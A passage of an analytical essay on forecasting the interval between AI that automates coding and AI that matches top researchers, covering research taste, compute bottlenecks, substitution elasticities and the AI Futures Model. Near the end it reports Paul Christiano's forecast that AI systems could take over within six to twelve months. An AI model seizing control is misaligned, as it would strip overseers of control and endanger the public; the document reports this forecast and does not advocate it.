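The available evidence, though indirect, suggests that AI currently lacks judgment. A direct test would only need to compare current systems with good researchers on the same open decisions. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, after METR's review in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training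 on its own. Infobae reports that METR heard at Anthropic that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

How long judgment will lag coding depends on how fast each is improving, so none of this shows that the lag will last years. Suppose coding reaches its milestone today and judgment is where coding was eighteen months ago. If judgment improves as fast as coding did, it will reach the same level in eighteen months. At half that rate, it will take three years. Matching the best researcher would take longer, though AI help with the research would save some time.

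The claim that judgment will lag far behind coding therefore needs measurements of both skills over several generations of models, including on decisions whose results emerge late. It also needs evidence that companies tried hard to improve models' judgment and made little progress. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) attributes coding agents' lead to the industry's early focus on engineering. If judgment is behind only because companies neglected it, it could catch up quickly. But the same article describes AI research as the one job that every serious competitor is trying to automate, and if judgment still lagged after years of such effort, that would suggest it is hard to improve.

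The best evidence against a long lag is the improvement in Anthropic's test of detours, where its best model's score rose from 51 to 64 percent between November 2025 and April 2026. That is quick, but the test covers the next step in an investigation, not the choice of what to investigate. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be like explaining jokes, which models were bad at for a time and then learned. This comparison is a reason to expect that AI will eventually acquire taste, but it doesn't indicate when.

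In 2025, Newman proposed a test of his view. Modest gains across a steadily widening range of research tasks would count against it, and large gains on the same few tasks, with no less human supervision, would count for it. The evidence on supervision so far goes against him. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff corrected Claude or took over from it fell steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks, though those tasks still began with a person deciding that something needed doing.

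## The case that computing power for experiments sets the pace

Even researchers with excellent judgment have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. If computing power sets the pace, a company with unlimited free programmers would soon have a long queue of finished programs waiting for chips, and its research would go only a little faster.

Suppose a team has enough chips for ten training runs at a time, each lasting a week. The chips are busy 80 percent of the time and idle for the rest while the engineers finish the code, so the team completes eight runs a week. With instant coding it would complete ten, a gain of 25 percent. Adding more programmers would not increase that gain.

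The programmers might still find ways to learn more from each run. Tom Davidson gives the sceptics' reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he thinks compute is less of an obstacle than they do. They argue that such savings run out once the experiments are as efficient as they can be. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, research would speed up for a while and then slow down.

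### Ideas that need large tests

The size of a convincing test matters as much as the number of chips. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, says that much of the dispute depends on whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, AI systems could try thousands of ideas using little computing power on each; otherwise, the computing power needed for a test rises with the size of the company's biggest model.

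Suppose a company's biggest training run uses 1,000 units of compute, and a convincing test needs a run 1 percent as large. With another 1,000 units for experiments, the company can do 100 tests of 10 units each. A few years later, its experiment budget has doubled to 2,000 units, but its biggest run uses 4,000. Each test now takes 40 units, so the company can do only 50 tests, half as many as before.

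*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that suggest something similar for the world as a whole. The compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At those rates, the number of experiments that could be run at a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute falls by a sixth to a third every year.

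### Where the computing power goes

AI companies already spend most of their research computing power on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split for OpenAI and two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
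|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest covers experiments as well as making artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. Dollar figures also overstate how much calculation the experiments involve, because chips sit idle more often in research than in a final training run.

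These shares show that companies value experiments highly, but a company could use 90 percent of its research compute on them and still gain more from another good engineer than from another thousand chips. The compute view depends on how well engineers and chips can replace each other.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily one input can stand in for another. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

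*Y* = [*a* · *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *a* is the weight on compute. Some forecasting models, including the AI Futures Model, use a function of this kind.

If *K* and *L* both equal 1 today and have equal weights, *Y* is also 1. Labour then grows tenfold while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*), so the pace is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. More labour can only shrink the 0.05, so the pace can never exceed 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function and the pace is √10, or about 3.2. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 · √10)², or about 4.3.

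| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results at every elasticity, and the differences become enormous only with larger increases. If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, output can also grow a great deal before it nears its ceiling.

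Giving labour and compute equal weights is only a convenient assumption. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of companies' research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output, which would put the weight on compute at about two-thirds. Ten times as much labour would then multiply research output by 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0 at elasticities of substitution of 0.5, 1 and 2.

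The formula also treats all research labour as one quantity. An AC supplies only coding, so it could multiply the number of programmers by a thousand but raise *L* by much less.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

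The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff and the elasticity is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per employee. At an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the production function. In the raw-compute version, research needs computing power, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes labour a very good replacement for compute. In the near-frontier version, research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

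The two versions lead to opposite conclusions because they use different prices. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages. Raw computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, so the shift looks like companies using chips in place of people. But near-frontier experiments got more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as the price rose, they presumably couldn't replace those experiments with people.

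The data are too weak to decide between the versions. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are estimates based on job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Denain and Wu's figures for the same year have OpenAI spending about nine dollars elsewhere for each dollar on final training runs. The press report may have counted many unreleased runs as training.

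An error in the ratio would affect the two estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives a reason to think it changes. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The near-frontier estimate is affected most, because a fixed ratio means assuming that companies could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong.

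The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, although they describe the result as similar. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. That month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described the evidence on compute as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, leaves out experiment compute but cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that it limits progress.

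Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. An easier way is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But few managers could answer precisely enough to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone makes research 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.

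### Davidson's replies

Economists have also estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace if compute stayed fixed. Davidson gives such figures little weight because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. They also reflect only the effect of hiring more workers, while AI workers could become smarter and faster too. He finds a limit below 10 times the present pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, so he estimates an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

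That range depends on Davidson's guess about what abundant labour could achieve. Most of the five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 were less optimistic, with four thinking that 900 times as much labour would make progress at most ten times as fast. With equal weights, the formula gives a speed-up of about ten at an elasticity of 0.83, so their guesses fit the bottom of Davidson's range or something lower. Since both sides are guessing about the total, the particular savings he has in mind are worth examining.

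Researchers short of computing power could run smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues agree that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and think better prediction methods are plausible. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the idea that every discovery needs such experiments. But if labour was the scarcer input during those years, losing some experiments would have done little harm, and a shortage of computing power would start to hold back progress only once AI made labour plentiful. Ho and Whitfill also consider the evidence for a steady rate of algorithmic progress weak. Small experiments would also miss innovations that help only at large scale.

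Smaller experiments bring a lasting acceleration only if they keep shrinking relative to the largest models. Researchers who learn to work with runs a tenth of the usual size can do ten times as many, but they gain that speedup only once. This one-time gain may shorten the time between an AC and an SAR, even if it could not sustain an intelligence explosion.

Davidson also expects better-chosen experiments. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. An AC alone would not bring this gain, which would come gradually as AI systems' taste improved, with much of it arriving only near the end of the interval.

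An AC could reduce bugs and wasted runs much sooner. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs as reasons why research uses chips less efficiently than final training does. How much an AC could save depends on how much the company wastes now. If useless runs take up a third of its experiment compute, eliminating them would allow 1.5 times as many useful runs, and if they take up half, twice as many. Once the useless runs are gone, no further savings of this kind are possible.

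More efficient code might free compute indefinitely. Davidson argues that if new algorithms need half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms make the final training run more efficient, so the company's best model becomes more capable. If experiments must keep up with that model, the company can run no more of them than before. Davidson's reply works for experiments that stay at one level of capability, so the question is again whether experiments must grow with the best model.

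Some of these improvements are also limited in size. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency and can at most double in speed. Amdahl's law applies to compute as well. If two necessary processes each use 50 units of compute and AI cuts one of them to 5, the total falls only from 100 units to 55.

Finally, companies could shift to research that needs less compute. Davidson argues that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better tools around a model or better training data, and that companies will choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. He borrows the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that businesses handle a sudden supply of labour badly until they invent new ways of working. That normally takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks.

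Companies with few chips provide a partial test of how much computing power matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a company that is behind can run fewer experiments by learning from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A leading company has nobody to copy, so DeepSeek's success is only weak evidence that the leaders could manage with less compute.

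Davidson concludes that compute probably won't be a serious obstacle until AI has accelerated research a great deal. He argues that elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, when labour has grown only a thousandfold, research is 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. That threefold difference is large for anyone estimating the interval between an AC and an SAR.

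### Moving more compute to research

The argument so far rests on a fixed amount of compute for experiments, but a company could move chips from other uses. Cancelling final training runs would free little compute. If they use 10 percent of R&D compute, cancelling all of them would leave only 11 percent more for the rest of R&D.

Serving customers uses far more compute than final training runs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). A company with this split could have about 2.2 times as much compute for experiments if it shut down both its products and its final training runs. But it would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips, so a smaller shift is more realistic.

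Buying or renting more chips makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If growth continued at that rate, a company would have 16 times as much compute two years after an AC arrived. Experiments that must grow with the largest models would use up much of the increase. Still, at these growth rates, a shortage of compute would slow research but not stop it.

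AI workers need chips too, but perhaps not many, so labour would become abundant long before experiments did. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's inference compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need as much computing power to run as today's models. Even 1 percent of that compute could run the equivalent of at least 20,000 researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands.

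### Why scarce compute makes taste more valuable

When experiments are scarce, a company gains more from choosing them well than from coding them faster. If better taste in choosing experiments counts as extra compute, the production function can be used to calculate how much more. Suppose AI has already multiplied labour by 10, and the company can either double its labour again or double what it learns from each experiment.

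| Elasticity | Gain from doubling labour again | Gain from doubling the value of each experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 21% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding coders barely helps, while better taste helps nearly as much as doubling everything. At an elasticity of 2, the company does better by adding labour and trying more things, as the engineering view suggests.

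If compute is the bottleneck, an AC adds coding labor, which will soon be plentiful, and the time from an AC to an SAR depends heavily on how fast AI systems acquire research taste. A company could use some of its scarce chips to train that taste, but it would also need experiments to find out whether the systems' choices had improved, and those would compete with the rest of its research for the same chips.

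## How forecasters model the time between the two milestones

Forecasters model the gap by estimating how much work will remain once AI systems do all the coding, and how fast a company will then do that work. The engineering and judgment views differ on how much work will remain, while the compute view is about how fast it can be done.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that had just built an SC but could not use it for research. With the same staff and no extra computing power, how long would the company need to build an SAR? They considered four possibilities:

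| What the SC still lacks | Chance | Years of work for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that take no more compute to train than the SC did | 25% | 2 (range 1 to 4) |
| Skills that take much more compute to train | 30% | About 5 (range 2 to 15) |
| Something that requires a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 (range 2 to 15) |

The forecasters condensed the table into a 15 percent chance of no gap between the two milestones. If there is a gap, their median estimate is four years, with an 80 percent chance that it lasts between 1.5 and 10 years.

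Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the possibility that there is no gap between the two milestones, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. If the system lacked some research skills, the company would need new exercises to train them, such as managing a team of AI coders or predicting breakthroughs made after the system's training data ends. Such exercises are hard to grade, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that so are some of the coding tasks a superhuman coder must already have learned. A scientific advance might be necessary if research requires learning from very few examples and coding does not.

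AI help shortens these years. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an SC makes algorithmic progress 5 times as fast and an SAR 25 times. They reached the second figure in two ways:

- They imagined every employee working 30 times as fast. The chips would be no faster, so each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power behind it. Drawing on two informal polls, one of 185 people and one of six, they guessed that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22 percent, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then took something off for shared blind spots. The result was 26.
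- They took the answers of Forethought's five interviewees, which averaged about 5. They doubled this because the interviewees had estimated overall progress, about half of which comes from extra training compute, and multiplied by the same 2.5. The result was 24.

The agreement surprised them, but it is weaker than it looks because both calculations use the factor of 2.5, which they derived from a survey of eight friends at AI companies.

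At 5 times the usual pace, four years of human work takes about ten months, and at 25 times it takes about two months. If the pace rises smoothly from 5 to 25, the work takes about five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which includes the chance of no gap, gave a median of 0.3 years, or about four months, and a 10% chance of a gap longer than 0.95 years. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years and a 10% chance of a gap longer than 2.1 years.

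These short gaps depend as much on the assumed speed-ups as on the amount of work. If both speed-ups were half as large, the gaps would be twice as long.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the same advance would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

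### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. Its developers no longer guess directly how many years of human work separate the milestones. They calculate the gap from the way coding, computing power and taste combine:

1. AI systems take over a growing share of coding tasks until an AC does them all. Adding coders brings diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as coders who work ten times as fast.
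2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company completes. The developers use the production function from the debate over compute, with an elasticity of about 0.87, so extra coders help less and less if compute stays fixed.
3. The number of experiments times taste gives research effort.
4. Research effort improves the company's algorithms, though each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
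5. Better algorithms and more training compute produce a more capable AI system with better taste, which then does the next round of research.

The fourth step follows a standard formula from the economics of growth:

*g* = *T* · *X* / *S*^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of software efficiency (how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training compute), *T* is taste, *X* is the number of experiments, *S* is the efficiency reached so far, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose *T*, *X* and *S* all start at 1 and β is 0.5. If an AC doubles the number of experiments, efficiency at first grows twice as fast. Once efficiency has quadrupled, *S*^β is 2, so growth is back at its old rate unless taste has improved or the number of experiments has risen further.

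The gap between AC and SAR therefore depends on how much an AC speeds up research, how good its taste is when it arrives, and how fast taste improves afterwards. The developers measure overall progress in effective compute, the training compute a company would need to match a system using today's methods. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year before the AC arrives, with better software and extra training compute each contributing a factor of about 3.2. Suppose also that the best human researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median in taste. With these invented growth figures, the gap could be anything from two months to two years:

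| Speed-up of software progress from the AC | Taste of the AC on arrival | Gain in taste per tenfold rise in effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Median researcher | 1 standard deviation | 25 months |
| 5 times | Median researcher | 1 standard deviation | 12 months |
| 2 times | 2 standard deviations above median | 1 standard deviation | 9 months |
| 2 times | Median researcher | 2 standard deviations | 12 months |
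| 5 times | 2 standard deviations above median | 2 standard deviations | 2 months |

The table ignores both the extra speed from improving taste and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The full model includes both.

### The scale for taste

In the model, researchers' taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. The developers place the best researchers at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and assume that they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies that value by about 1.5.

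| Standard deviations above the median | Value per experiment | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The median researcher |
| 1 | 1.5 | About the 84th percentile |
| 2 | 2.3 | About the 98th percentile |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | The best human researchers, and an SAR |
| 6.2 | 14 | Nobody |
| 9.3 | 51 | A "superintelligent AI researcher" |

The last row describes a later milestone, a system whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If taste follows this curve, only about one person in nine quintillion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody can have observed how good such a person's ideas are.

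A commenter who had spent about an hour going through the model with its developers said they had no idea whether a researcher at that level would find ideas 50 times better. One developer responded by citing a survey of twelve people, whose replies suggest that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as across its upper half. The developer warned against trusting so small a survey, and even a large one could only support the curve within the human range. The model also has a ceiling on taste, but the level of that ceiling is a guess.

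These doubts mostly concern what happens after an SAR exists. The gap before it depends only on the part of the scale up to 3.7. The average researcher scores about 1.1 on the model's curve, so replacing all human researchers with SARs would multiply research effort by about 3.4, even without more experiments.

The commenter's other objection does concern the gap. The model gives a company the average research taste of its researchers, with AI systems replacing the people they outperform. But if a company's best few researchers choose directions for everyone else, the company already gets much of the benefit of their taste. AI systems at the median researcher's level would then add little, and most of the gain would come only shortly before the SAR. A developer replied that the team had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

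Another commenter questioned whether taste is a fixed quantity. On this view, researchers acquire taste from experience with experiments, and it loses value as the field moves to problems where that experience no longer applies. An AC that ran many experiments could acquire taste quickly but would have to keep renewing it.

### The taste-only loop

AI systems with better research taste do better research, which can produce AI systems with still better taste. The developers ask whether this loop could speed up without more chips or better coding, which they call a taste-only singularity.

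Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, taste is proportional to *S*^*m*, so the growth rate in the formula above is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows down if *m* is smaller.

Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. With the developers' median values, β/*m* is about 1.27, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the next two would take about 8 and 6 months. This pattern would continue until the system reached some limit, and all the doublings together would fit into about 40 months.

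The median case therefore has no runaway loop. But the developers are very unsure of the values, and in 38 percent of their simulations, successive doublings take less time. In 17 percent, the loop is at least as strong as in the 2025 forecast.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that the loop is plausible because research taste has much room to improve. The best researchers may get about ten times as much from an experiment as those at the 90th percentile, though their brains and experience are almost the same. If small differences can affect taste that much, a differently built mind might do far better than any person. A reply agrees that taste may be trainable, because AI systems could practise predicting the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which no person has time to do.

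The loop only works if taste has room to improve, but even with a lot of room, taste could improve more slowly than ideas get harder to find. The variation among people may also make the effect of taste look larger than it is, because successful researchers often get more computing power and better colleagues, and some were lucky.

The condition applies once AI does all the research, so it mainly matters after an SAR. Between the two milestones, people still make many of the choices, and better AI taste helps only where it surpasses theirs. Even a feedback loop that weakens over time could produce an SAR, because AI systems only have to improve from an AC's taste to that of the best human.

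### The spread of outcomes and Lifland's adjustments

The developers run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In the middle run with Lifland's settings, artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives about five years after an AC. An ASI outperforms the best people at almost every mental task by twice as much as those people outperform the median professional.

Lifland doesn't accept this output as it stands. He raises the chances of a fast course:

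| Time from AC to ASI | Model's output | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

One of his reasons is that the model omits how AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These changes take longer than software improvements, so they do more to raise the three-year figure. He also expects, like Davidson, that companies will shift to research that needs less compute. He thinks unknown errors in the model probably make its takeoff too fast, but he gives the other considerations more weight.

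In these forecasts, an SAR comes before an ASI, so the time from AC to SAR must be shorter than the time from AC to ASI. Lifland's figures therefore imply at least a 30 percent chance that an SAR follows an AC within a year, and at least a 60 percent chance within three years.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 2030 for an AC and 2031 for an SAR, each a year later than the model's result with his settings. His medians suggest a gap of around a year, but only roughly, since the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap.

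In the model, the later the automated coder (AC) arrives, the longer it then takes to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI). One developer delayed the AC to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and both times ASI came a little over four years later. He attributed the longer gap mostly to compute growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo is not convinced, because a late AC might arrive when there are enormous stocks of chips and could improve very quickly.

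### Which numbers rest on data

The developers say that only some of the model's values have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The best-supported values mostly affect when the AC arrives, and the time between the two milestones depends largely on the least-supported ones.

| Quantity | Basis | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding tasks AI can complete | METR's measurements | Date of the AC |
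| Growth of compute | Past growth, with guesses about future slowing | Both |
| Speed of research with unlimited coders | Judgment; the 90 percent range runs from 2 to 201 times | The gap |
| Taste of an AC on arrival | Judgment | The gap |
| How fast AI taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures | The gap and everything after it |
| Advantage of the best human researchers | Small surveys and judgment | The gap and everything after it |
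| Value of taste beyond the human range | Extrapolation | What follows an SAR |

The time from AC to ASI is especially sensitive to how fast AI's research taste improves. The developers estimated this from how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. That may bias the estimate toward a short gap, because the data come from skills that can be scored. Taste is hard to score and may improve more slowly for that reason.

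Even measurements of coding need interpretation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. An engineer who is twice as fast today would be three times as fast after one doubling and five times as fast after two. This may give a better date for the AC, but it doesn't measure taste.

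### Models that do not separate out taste

Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, without singling out coding or taste. Its central quantity is the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. If that took 1,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take three years, or less if AI sped up the research.

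Davidson's interval starts when AI does a fifth of the tasks, probably well before an AC exists, so only the part after an AC arrives would count as the gap between AC and SAR. On the judgment view, choosing research directions would be among the last tasks to be automated, and automating it could take up most of that gap. Davidson's approach avoids having to put taste on a numerical scale, but it requires a guess about how much compute the hardest tasks need.

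Kwa built a smaller version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to inspect. According to METR's *Notes*, this version predicts that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. The last 1 percent could still delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if it included the hardest judgments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Whitfill and their colleagues ask whether AI's help with research could keep AI progress accelerating. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI leads, through better research, to another 5 percent, then 2.5 and so on. The total approaches 20 percent and the process dies out. If the first 10 percent led to another 11 and the pattern continued, each round would be larger than the last. They found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. An AC could strengthen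 it, and as with the taste-only loop, the gap could be short even if the feedback eventually died out.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasts of the gap changed when METR estimated, in its report on Anthropic, that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent.

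They now all expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028. Several methods contribute to the forecast:

| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
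| Extrapolation from AI's speed-up of software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

These dates imply a short gap between an AC and an SAR. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that its model was not close to replacing its engineers. If no company had an AC at the end of that month, the gap would be less than seven months for an SAR in February 2027, less than a year and a half for one at the end of 2027, and less than two years for one in mid-2028. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's median for an AC at mid-2028. In August he gave an SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, which put the two medians about half a year apart.

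The earliest date in the table is the least trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every run in which AI sped up progress too little by November. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Discarding runs this way is sensible if the model is right and the world happens to match one of its rarer runs. But a model that gives an observation so small a chance may itself be wrong, and the remaining runs are then a poor guide. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, produced later dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

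The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, AI contributed less than 1.7-fold, and the forecasts that start from that figure are too early. He adds that faster AI research is little guide to how soon an SAR would lead to superintelligence, because AI may need data from other fields. That objection concerns the period after an SAR, so it doesn't affect estimates of the gap before it.

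In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark extrapolations predict. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than such extrapolations implied. If coding ability on real projects lags in the same way, the AC may come later, but the gap between the two milestones would be longer only if judgment lagged by more than coding did.

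Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave a more alarming forecast that month. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Speaking only for himself, Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

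Christiano's forecast is about takeover, not an SAR. If a takeover required AI that could do all AI research, any remaining gap between AC and SAR would have to fit within those six to twelve months. If AI could take over without having the best researchers' judgment, his forecast would not limit the gap. He describes a serious possibility, and Mother Jones reports that most people who fear such disasters still expect them to be years away. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised if companies that didn't try to slow down had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

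## Whether past AI progress came from scale and engineering or from new ideas

The forecasting models assume that more research effort reliably produces better algorithms. The field's history is one check on that assumption. If past progress came from larger training runs and many small engineering gains, an AC could continue it with little human help, and an SAR should follow soon. But if it came from a few rare ideas, an AC might make small improvements for years without finding the next major idea.

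### Measuring progress in saved compute

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. If reaching a certain score took 100 units of compute in 2024 and 25 in 2025, methods became four times as efficient in a year.

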